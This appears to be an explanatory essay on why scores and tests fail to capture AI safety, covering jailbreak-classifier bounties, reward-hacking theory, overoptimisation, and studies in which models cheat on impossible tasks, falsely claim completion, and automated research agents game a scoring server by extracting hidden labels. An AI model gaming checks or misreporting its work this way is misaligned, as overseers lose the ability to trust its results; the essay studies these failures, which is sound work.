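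In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about long-term dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Much of the tournament remains unscored, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined accuracy on 38 near-term questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well. This is some evidence about their general skill, but it doesn't show whose estimates of the long-term dangers were better.

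Instead of catastrophes, a system can train on local outbreaks, near-accidents and minor cyberattacks, which happen often enough to provide frequent feedback. This teaches useful habits, such as looking up how often similar things have happened, but it leaves out whatever makes the largest events different. A system that correctly predicts whether five people will catch a virus may still fail to recognise the one outbreak in ten thousand that spreads worldwide. Simulated pandemics could provide any number of large events, but the system would learn how often they happen in the simulation, a frequency its designers had to choose.

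### What a record without failures can show

People can estimate how common a failure might be even if it has never happened. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wanted surgeons to do this before claiming that an operation was free of complications.

If each trial has a probability p of failing and the trials are independent, the probability of N successes in a row is (1 − p)^N. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

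(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. This result is called the rule of three. After N trials without a failure, people can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Three hundred trials without a failure give a limit of 1%, three thousand give 0.1%, and about three million give one in a million.

The approximation is good for more than about 30 trials. For the ten blood donors in Latent Labs' test, the exact formula gives 26%. The absence of a reaction in all ten is therefore compatible with a quarter of the population reacting.

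Ten thousand copies of an AI system can finish three million hour-long trials in under two weeks. But the trials have to be independent and realistic. If testers write 3,000 situations and reword each one a thousand times, the results may tell them little more than 3,000 trials would, which would leave the upper limit on the failure rate near 0.1%. If the situations differ from real use, the limit applies only to the tests. The acceptable failure rate also depends on the scale of use. At a failure rate of one in a million, a system that handles ten million requests a day still fails about ten times a day.

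We can't rerun world history to get a larger sample. If we treat the years as independent, the 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear war put an upper limit of about 3.7% on the annual probability of one. The historical record is arguably even weaker evidence about the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to observe a record that included it.

People usually know more about a system than its count of failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the record with earlier evidence by Bayesian methods, which start from a probability distribution for the failure rate and update it with each result. Suppose the earlier evidence is equivalent to one failure in a thousand trials. After another thousand trials without a failure, the estimate falls to one in two thousand. This can justify a lower estimate than the rule of three, but only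 if the earlier evidence concerns the same kind of system. For a new AI model, much of that evidence comes from weaker models, and people disagree about how well it applies to the new one.

### Opponents: classifiers that block dangerous requests

A safeguard against misuse is much easier to test often, because AI companies receive millions of requests and a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can classify each one in moments. But people who want forbidden information look for whatever the classifier misses. A jailbreak is a method of getting around a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for most questions in a field, such as chemical weapons.

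Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic turned written rules into a training objective.

1. People write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone obtain restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model writes many example requests and answers for each category. The category supplies the label, harmless or harmful.
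3. Other programs translate and reword the examples and generate simulated attacks, so that the classifier sees more variety.
4. Training lowers the classifier's loss on these labelled examples. The researchers add ordinary harmless conversations to reduce false alarms.
5. The developer chooses a threshold. If the estimated probability of harm exceeds it, the system blocks the request or stops the answer partway through.

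Training a model on examples generated from a set of rules turns a fuzzy judgement about where acceptable chemistry ends into a score that a computer can calculate millions of times. When the rules change, developers can generate new examples and train again, which is much quicker than asking experts to label everything by hand.

The threshold determines how the system trades one error for the other. Anthropic set its first prototype very strictly and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by the researchers' estimate, and none got usefully detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was unusable as a product.

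A later version was more practical. It blocked over 95% of simulated attacks that used techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the model's ordinary safety training alone. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 38,000 extra refusals a day at a company handling ten million conversations daily. Running the model cost 23.7% more. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug-bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak.

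*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that judges requests and answers together. The first generation judged them separately, which left weaknesses that further testing exposed. In the new system, a classifier that needs very little compute first checks the guarded model's internal activity and sends about 5.5% of conversations to a stronger classifier. The two make partly different mistakes, so combining their scores works better than using either alone.

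The researchers paid people to attack each version and counted high-risk flaws, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Version | Cost of the safeguard, relative to the first row | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt with new settings | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads request and answer together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
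| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, using internal activity | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The extra computing fell sharply, to about 1% for the final system by Anthropic's estimate. The evidence for greater security is weaker than it appears in the table. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The attempts were also not independent, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between versions. Still, nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing.

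### Why a fixed test goes stale

Suppose there are a thousand known ways to attack a classifier, and it blocks 956 of them. If attackers choose at random, 4.4% of attacks succeed. But attackers try different methods and share what works, so before long most of them use the 44 that get through. Nearly every attack then succeeds, while the classifier still blocks 95.6% of attacks on a test that covers all thousand methods. The developer can train it on the 44 failures and raise the test score to 100%, but the attackers then look for a method outside the original thousand.

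Against an opponent, the test set is a sample of past behaviour, and each improvement in the classifier gives attackers a reason to behave differently. Fixing a bug in a photo viewer doesn't raise this problem, because photos don't change in response to a patch. The rule of three also fails when attackers adapt, because blocking three million past attacks doesn't limit the success rate of a new one.

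The defender has some advantage because making a weapon requires many correct steps, so a single leaked answer may be of little use. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, they would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that partial protection can greatly reduce the danger. The argument fails if one method works at every step, so they concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

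Successful attacks may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference worries them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

Developers can train a system against an attacker. They lower the loss on the worst examples the attacker can find, rather than the average loss on a fixed set, then let the attacker search again. An AI attacker can do this at any time against a copy of the system, and developers can reset both afterwards, which gives them the fast, repeatable environment that real misuse doesn't offer. However, this training covers only the attacks that this attacker can discover, so a classifier may become very good at stopping those and remain weak against a more inventive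 person.

Paid human testers are slower but more varied, and they report what they find. A real attacker who succeeds has usually evaded the classifier, so the developer may never learn of the failure, and then can't train on it. But participants in the first programme earned their reward once they got answers with half the detail an unguarded model would give, so they had little reason to look for more powerful attacks. Many of the best reports described attacks that exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading of answers rather than in the classifiers.

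The third version in the table is the clearest reason for caution about simulated opponents. Its paid testers found no universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks after considerable effort and with the help of automated tools.

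## What optimisation does to an incomplete objective

Scores based on binding strength, test results or simulated attacks all leave out part of what people want. The harm depends on what is left out and how strongly training optimises the score. Some aims can't be expressed as a reward at all, so the omission can begin before training.

### Aims that a reward cannot express

In reinforcement learning theory, an agent moves between states and chooses an action in each one. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. A Markov reward is a number that depends only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of these rewards.

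Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. For example, a designer may name a set of acceptable policies for which no Markov reward makes all of them best and every other policy worse.

A small invented example shows why. A company wants a different firewall in each of its two offices, so that one product's flaw can't expose both. An agent visits each office once and installs firewall A or firewall B, and its choice has no effect on where it goes next. Write r₁(A) for the reward for installing A in office 1, and so on. The four possible policies then have these values:

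V(AB) = r₁(A) + r₂(B)

V(BA) = r₁(B) + r₂(A)

V(AA) = r₁(A) + r₂(A)

V(BB) = r₁(B) + r₂(B)

The first two lines contain the same four rewards as the last two, so V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB). If AB and BA were both better than AA and BB, the left side would be larger than the right, so no choice of rewards can make the two acceptable policies strictly best. If the designer makes AB and BA tie for best, AA and BB tie with them. Visiting one office more often doesn't help, because it multiplies the same terms on both sides.

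The proof no longer works if the state includes a record of the first choice, since the reward in office 2 can then depend on that choice. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) discuss this repair in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* and show that, under their assumptions, a Markov reward can express a preference exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The fifth implies that earlier events never reverse which of two continuations is better. The original preference violates it, because A is the right choice for office 2 after B in office 1 but the wrong choice after A. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that some other ways of writing objectives, such as formulas in temporal logic, can express a two-state preference of this kind, although temporal logic cannot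 express some preferences that Markov rewards can.

Developers of language models usually score a whole attempt at once, so the score could depend on both firewalls. The same limit still applies across attempts that are scored separately. If a model writes a thousand patches and each gets its own score, no way of assigning those scores can reward the patches for having different weaknesses from one another. This matters for any plan that relies on several protections not failing together.

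Limits on risk violate a different axiom. Suppose a developer wants the most useful system whose average risk of an accident is at most 1%. System X has a usefulness of 10 and a risk of 2%, while system Y has a usefulness of 5 and no risk, so Y is better because X exceeds the limit. If the developer runs the system on only half of the days, X has an average usefulness of 5 and a risk of 1%, while Y has 2.5 and no risk. X is now within the limit and is better. A single reward averaged over the days would rank X and Y in the same order both times. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. Developers can subtract a penalty for risk from the reward, but they have to choose its size, and a penalty that works for one set of options may allow too much risk with another.

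Tasks that no reward can express are common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for environments with a few states and actions, and under nearly every setting they tried, rewards could express only some of the sets. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a complete description of the environment. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

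### When a proxy can mislead

Even if some reward would express the aim, designers often use a simpler one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines exactly when this is risky. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if moving from some policy to another raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a true value and a proxy value, and the robot adds up the values of the rooms it cleans.

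| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen |

The two safe proxies are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also act at random. In the first row, cleaning the attic with probability one half is worth 0.5 on both the true measure and the proxy. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 on the true measure and 0 on the proxy. The measures rank these two options in opposite order, so this pair is hackable as well.

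Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Among all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards are unhackable if and only if one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, or they are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order.

The simplest version of the proof mixes two policies. Suppose a pair is unhackable and neither reward is trivial. Take a policy that is best on both rewards and one that is worst on both, and let the agent follow the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's score rises steadily on both rewards, so any other policy P scores the same as some mixture on the true reward and some mixture on the proxy. If P matched λ = 0.6 on the true reward and λ = 0.4 on the proxy, the mixture with λ = 0.5 would score higher than P on the proxy and lower on the true reward,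 which would make the pair hackable. The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every P, so both rewards rank all policies identically. This version assumes the agent can choose a policy at random at the start and follow it throughout. A longer proof covers agents that choose actions at random separately in each state.

The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum. Its assumption about random behaviour is realistic for a language model, which samples its words from a probability distribution. In this strict sense, almost any simplified score for a protective task is hackable.

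The theorem guarantees only that a bad pair of policies exists; training may not find it, and the loss may be small. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, a dishwashing robot's reward is flawed because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though no robot will discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan and others, who deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found that training led to reward hacking in five. They advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy separately before deployment. That works for a program whose patches experts can review, but an overall safety assessment has no independent measure of success to validate against.

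### What happens to whatever the score omits

People often simplify a score by leaving out whatever is hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to the omitted parts when resources are limited.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers score the system only on revenue and engagement quality, because those are easier to measure.

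Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and variety and well-being at 7 each. The table shows what happens as the system shifts resources to raise its score. The starting values are invented, and the omitted attributes can't fall below 0.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Variety and well-being, each | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
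| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises at every step, while the true value rises at first and then falls below where it began. Someone who checked the system halfway through would see that both had risen and might conclude that the score was sound.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise the score. The true value doesn't always fall. If the limit applied to the sum of the four numbers instead of the sum of their squares, each unit taken from variety would add one unit of revenue, and the true value would stay at 16. The loss comes from diminishing returns, where each further unit of revenue uses more attention than the last or matters less to the designers. Under such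 conditions, the loss has no limit if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

They also prove that two remedies work within their model. The first forbids the system from changing any omitted attribute, so that every gain in the score is a real gain. This is similar to MIRI's idea of penalising large effects and has the same difficulty, which is that the system must avoid harming things nobody has listed. The second changes the score as conditions change. At the start of the example, a small gain in revenue is worth much more than the same use of attention on variety, so raising the designers' score is a real improvement. When all four attributes are at 5, they are equally worth improving, and the designers should stop the system or choose a new score. They can do this only if they can see the omitted attributes, the system changes the world slowly enough, and it doesn't prevent them from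 intervening.

A score can also go wrong by including something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that reward the goal but also give a small reward for a step towards it. For example, a security agent might have to gather evidence and then remove an intruder. If each removal earns 100 points and each new case takes 100 steps to arise and resolve, an agent that does the job properly earns 1 point per step. Suppose the designers also give 2 points, only 2% of the reward for a removal, for each step spent gathering evidence. The agent can then earn 2 points per step by gathering evidence forever and never removing anyone.

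### Measuring how far optimisation can go

People can't tell in advance where the true value starts to fall, and measuring it takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model and defined its scores as the true value. They had this model compare pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

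They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Both methods move the model's answers away from what it would originally have written. Gao and colleagues measured this distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score followed these formulas:

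best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it returns to its starting value. The proxy score keeps rising past both peaks.

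Best-of-n optimises gently because d grows very slowly with n. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at about 1,400 answers per question and fall back to its starting value at about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Making the optimised language model larger did not make overoptimisation noticeably worse. A penalty for moving away from the original model is a common safeguard, but in this experiment it had the same effect as stopping training early.

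Ordinary noise in the score contributes to these curves. If half of the variation in a score is noise, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. This makes gains smaller than they look, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Such noise alone can't explain why the gold score fell, so some answers must have scored well because of features that made them worse.

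The experiment used GPT-3 models, which are now outdated, and its gold standard was another model instead of people. The general pattern has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier work often took the proxy as given and did not ask how far a developer can optimise with a particular amount of preference data, which is what a developer needs to know. The paper presents accurate laws of this kind as an eventual goal.

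Gao and colleagues could stop optimising when the gold score peaked because they could measure it. A developer who trains a model to write convincing safety assessments has only the proxy score, which is still rising when the assessments start to get worse.

### Cheating in current models

Faulty tests and easily fooled graders can produce wrong scores. Testers can find out whether a model will exploit such faults by giving it a task with no honest solution. Any program that passes the tests must then have cheated, so nobody has to judge whether a success was genuine.

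According to the developers' reports that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. These rates measure different behaviours, so they can't be used to rank the models. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of tests on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results with and without an instruction not to cheat.

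| Impossible task | Model | Cheated, no such instruction | Cheated, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every comparison, and the instruction against cheating helped it more. Opus 4.6 cheated more on the interface tasks when given that instruction. The samples may be small, since all the coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts each. In that case, the difference between 45% and 37.5% is only three attempts and could easily be chance. The rates are also weak evidence about ordinary use, where most tasks have honest solutions. They show that these models often know how to raise a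 score without doing the work and will do so when nothing else succeeds.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes a subtler version on large tasks that are hard to check. In his experience, AI systems are improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing it. He had separate copies of the model review the work, which helped, but some write-ups still persuaded reviewers that a task was complete when it wasn't, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. The reviewers' ratings could also be a poor guide to real progress, partly because the runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. Training on those ratings would reward the cheating.

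His evidence is mostly personal experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually difficult, long, unsupervised work. He suspects the main cause is how developers graded hard-to-check tasks in training. He calls the resulting tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and doesn't think it comes from a coherent hidden plan. He gives about a 70% chance that the problem will be much smaller within a year on tasks like his, measured against what models can do by then. But he thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on fuzzy tasks where checking the work is almost as hard as doing it.

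### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Learning to cheat on programming tests may make a model a worse programmer, but the greater worry is that the model will also behave worse elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this by training models in a setting where some of them learned to hack the reward. Misalignment scores rose clearly once a model began to hack, with no such rise in models that never learned to.

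One explanation is that training on cheating also teaches the model what kind of system it is. If cheating is something only an untrustworthy assistant would do, rewarding it makes other untrustworthy behaviour more likely. Inoculation prompting is meant to break this link. During training, developers add a prompt that presents the hacking as acceptable in this setting, so the model can hack without acting against anyone's wishes. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained this way had misalignment scores very similar to those of models that had never hacked.

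The researchers also tried to get the same benefit without the prompt, by first training a model on artificial documents which said that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The trained model expressed this belief much more often than the original model did, even under adversarial questioning and in debate, and judged its own hacking more favourably. But training on the documents did not inoculate it against emergent misalignment. A model's stated beliefs about its behaviour are therefore an unreliable guide to how that behaviour will spread.

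Inoculation limits the spread of misbehaviour but leaves the faulty score in place, so the model can still learn to cheat. Greenblatt writes that such techniques have not solved the problems he sees in practice. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) states in its subtitle that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind "contextual triggers". A model might then pass ordinary tests but misbehave when a request resembles the setting where it learned to cheat.

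Greenblatt describes another way cheating could lead to something worse. Training rewards models that exploit the graders, while companies prefer training methods whose models behave well in use. These pressures favour a model that cheats in training and hides the tendency afterwards. A scheming model, which covertly pursues an aim of its own, would fit that description, but so would some less dangerous models, such as one that has learned to cheat only in training environments. Good behaviour in use would not show which kind of model it was.

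### Why a perfect score is not enough

Better graders would remove much of this cheating. But Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that even a flawless objective would not guarantee a model that satisfies it. They divide the gap between the trained model and the best possible one into three parts:

total gap = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

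Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent every possible rule. Estimation error arises because developers train on a sample of situations instead of all the situations the model will meet. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best weights. In practice, none of the three is exactly zero, so the trained model almost certainly falls short of its objective.

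This is true but not alarming by itself. A spam filter that misses one message in a thousand also falls short of its objective. Larger networks and longer training reduce the first and third errors, and the remaining mistakes may be harmless. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a fixed limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI, because nobody can predict when more optimisation will start to do harm. That conclusion needs further assumptions, including that strongly optimised systems tend to resist correction. Gao and colleagues, however, could predict the peak for proxies of different sizes, though only after fitting their formulas to gold scores.

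Estimation error is the most serious of the three for protective tasks, because it can remain large even when the training score is perfect. Suppose a model must answer yes or no about situations that differ in 30 yes-or-no features, which makes about 1.07 billion possible situations. If the training data gives the correct answer for a million of them, more than 2 to the power of a billion rules still fit every training example. These rules all get the same score, so the score can't influence which one training settles on.

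Neural networks tend to learn the simpler of these rules, which is a large part of why they work on new examples. But the simplest rule may be the wrong one. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learns to recognise insects from photographs in which they usually sit on leaves. The model learns to rely partly on the leaves and fails when an insect appears against another background. Its designers can test for this by photographing insects on other backgrounds, but developers can't safely give an untested AI system real power to see what it does.

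The inoculation experiments are direct evidence that the score doesn't determine what kind of model training produces. Training rewarded hacking with and without the added prompt, and the models learned to hack in both cases, but they behaved differently in situations that training had not scored.

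## Alignment research that has been given a score

Developers can't score an overall safety assessment in advance, but researchers can score some of the methods it relies on by testing them on cases where the researchers know the answer but keep it hidden. AI agents can then try to raise those scores.

### Performance gap recovered

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them using judgements that are often wrong. Researchers imitate this situation with two language models. A small model, the weak teacher, labels training examples for a larger model, the student, and gets many of the labels wrong. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student rises above its teacher anyway:

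PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when researchers train it on the correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the trained student reaches 81%, then

PGR = (81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 21 / 30 = 0.7

A student that copied all its teacher's mistakes would score 0, and one whose accuracy fell to 54% would score −0.2. The measure becomes unreliable when the gap is small. In this example, an error of one percentage point in measuring the student's accuracy changes PGR by about 0.03, but with a ceiling of 65% it would change PGR by 0.2.

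Researchers know the correct labels, so a program can calculate the score. They can also restore both models and repeat the experiment as often as they like. The real value V is how well a method would let people supervise a system more capable than themselves. The experiment uses one small model supervising another as a stand-in for this.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion weights, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The main task was to choose the better of two chat responses. Some test questions came from the same collections as the training data and some from different ones. The researchers set aside two other tasks, judging mathematics solutions and judging programs, to test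 later whether the agents' ideas carried over.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each on its own isolated computer that contained no correct labels. Each agent thought of a method, trained the student with it and sent the student's test answers to a separate server, which returned the PGR. The agents shared findings and code, and could submit answers without limit.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. This took about 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

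One of the agents' simpler methods scored 0.68 by training the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them with smaller steps. Another scored 0.75 by training only on the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's own representations. For instance, a label fitted better if examples that the student represented similarly had the same label. Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas intuitive but called this one "alien".

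*Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the agents did better when each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. They did worse when they had to follow a fixed research procedure.

The comparison with people is uneven because the human researchers tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also used the test score to choose between methods, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the winning method would do on new questions.

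### How the agents gamed PGR

The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it told the student to pick that answer and ignored the teacher.
- On the programming task, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. They also worked out which solutions came from the same language model and whether that model was usually right.
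- Some agents repeated the same training with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.
- Some agents extracted the correct labels from the scoring server.

In the last trick, the agents used only the score to learn the labels of the five questions they were least sure about. They changed one answer at a time and submitted again. If the test has 1,000 questions and the gap between teacher and ceiling is 30 points, accuracy rises by 0.1 points and PGR by about 0.003 when the new answer is right, and both fall by the same amount when it is wrong. Either change reveals the label.

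None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

The shortcuts on the mathematics and programming tasks are the most worrying because the student's answers were correct. PGR was high even though the methods showed nothing about how to learn from a weak teacher. Wen and colleagues report that the shortcuts also worked on test questions from a different source, so this standard safeguard did not catch them. Someone had to examine how each method worked to see that it did not address the research question.

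### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The researchers then took two of the methods developed on chat responses and applied them to the other tasks, adjusting their settings but not their design. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, and the programming score was still twice the human score. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on programming. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for programs.

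A test on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, produced a gain of 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. According to the technical account, the tested method had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 was apparently never tested on that model. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless reported that the best method's effect had "vanished", and Anthropic's summary also says that it tested the most effective method.

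The method Wen and colleagues tested estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the untrained student's preferences, and corrects the labels accordingly. In the production test, those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences badly, because they asked the model to answer A or B without letting it reason first. The result is therefore weak evidence that the agents' methods can't work on large models, but better evidence that a high PGR on two small models doesn't guarantee a gain elsewhere.

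### Repairing ten alignment failures

A second study, from August 2026, used agents to correct bad behaviour directly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks already measure. For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

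This has the same form as PGR, with a perfect score as the ceiling. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each. If a method closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 47% but the geometric mean is 33%. If it closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, the geometric mean is 0, so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark.

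Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train a small open model with two to seven billion weights. The agents could not use answers written by a stronger model or questions from the benchmark, and another copy of Claude checked their code for both before training began.

| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
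|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Contradicts what it believes when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people from different groups | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
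| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The best method the agents found for reducing deception asks the model a neutral question, such as what the capital of Australia is, and records the answer. It then trains the model to give the same answer when a user offers a $200 tip for a different one. A model trained only on such cases might learn to contradict whatever a user adds, so the method also uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true. The model has to accept the true statement and correct the false one.

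### What the repairs cost

The agents' methods had to preserve general ability, which Chen and colleagues measured with tests of knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method only if its score fell below the original model's by more than chance could explain. Each test had only a few hundred questions, so a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the reward-hacking method's mathematics score also fell by 10 points. The paper's summary says the methods preserve general capability, but its appendix says more accurately that the check "rules out a collapse".

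In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in GLM-4-32B, a larger open model. The highest-scoring version closed 48% of the measured safety gap, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed closed 21.6%. Refusing harmless requests was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. Without the check for such refusals, the agents would have delivered a less helpful model with a much better safety score.

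### Whether the repairs carried over

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also tested the methods with Petri, an automated auditing tool that makes up a new situation for each conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and judged the conversations, which lasted one, three or five turns. The repaired models behaved better for almost every failure and conversation length, at both model sizes.

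This success depended on using several benchmarks. When a team of agents tried to reduce prompt injection using a single benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On three benchmarks the team had not used, the figures were 69.4%, 2.0% and −11.9%. Nobody could have predicted these results from the first score. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, the average gain on unseen benchmarks was close to zero.

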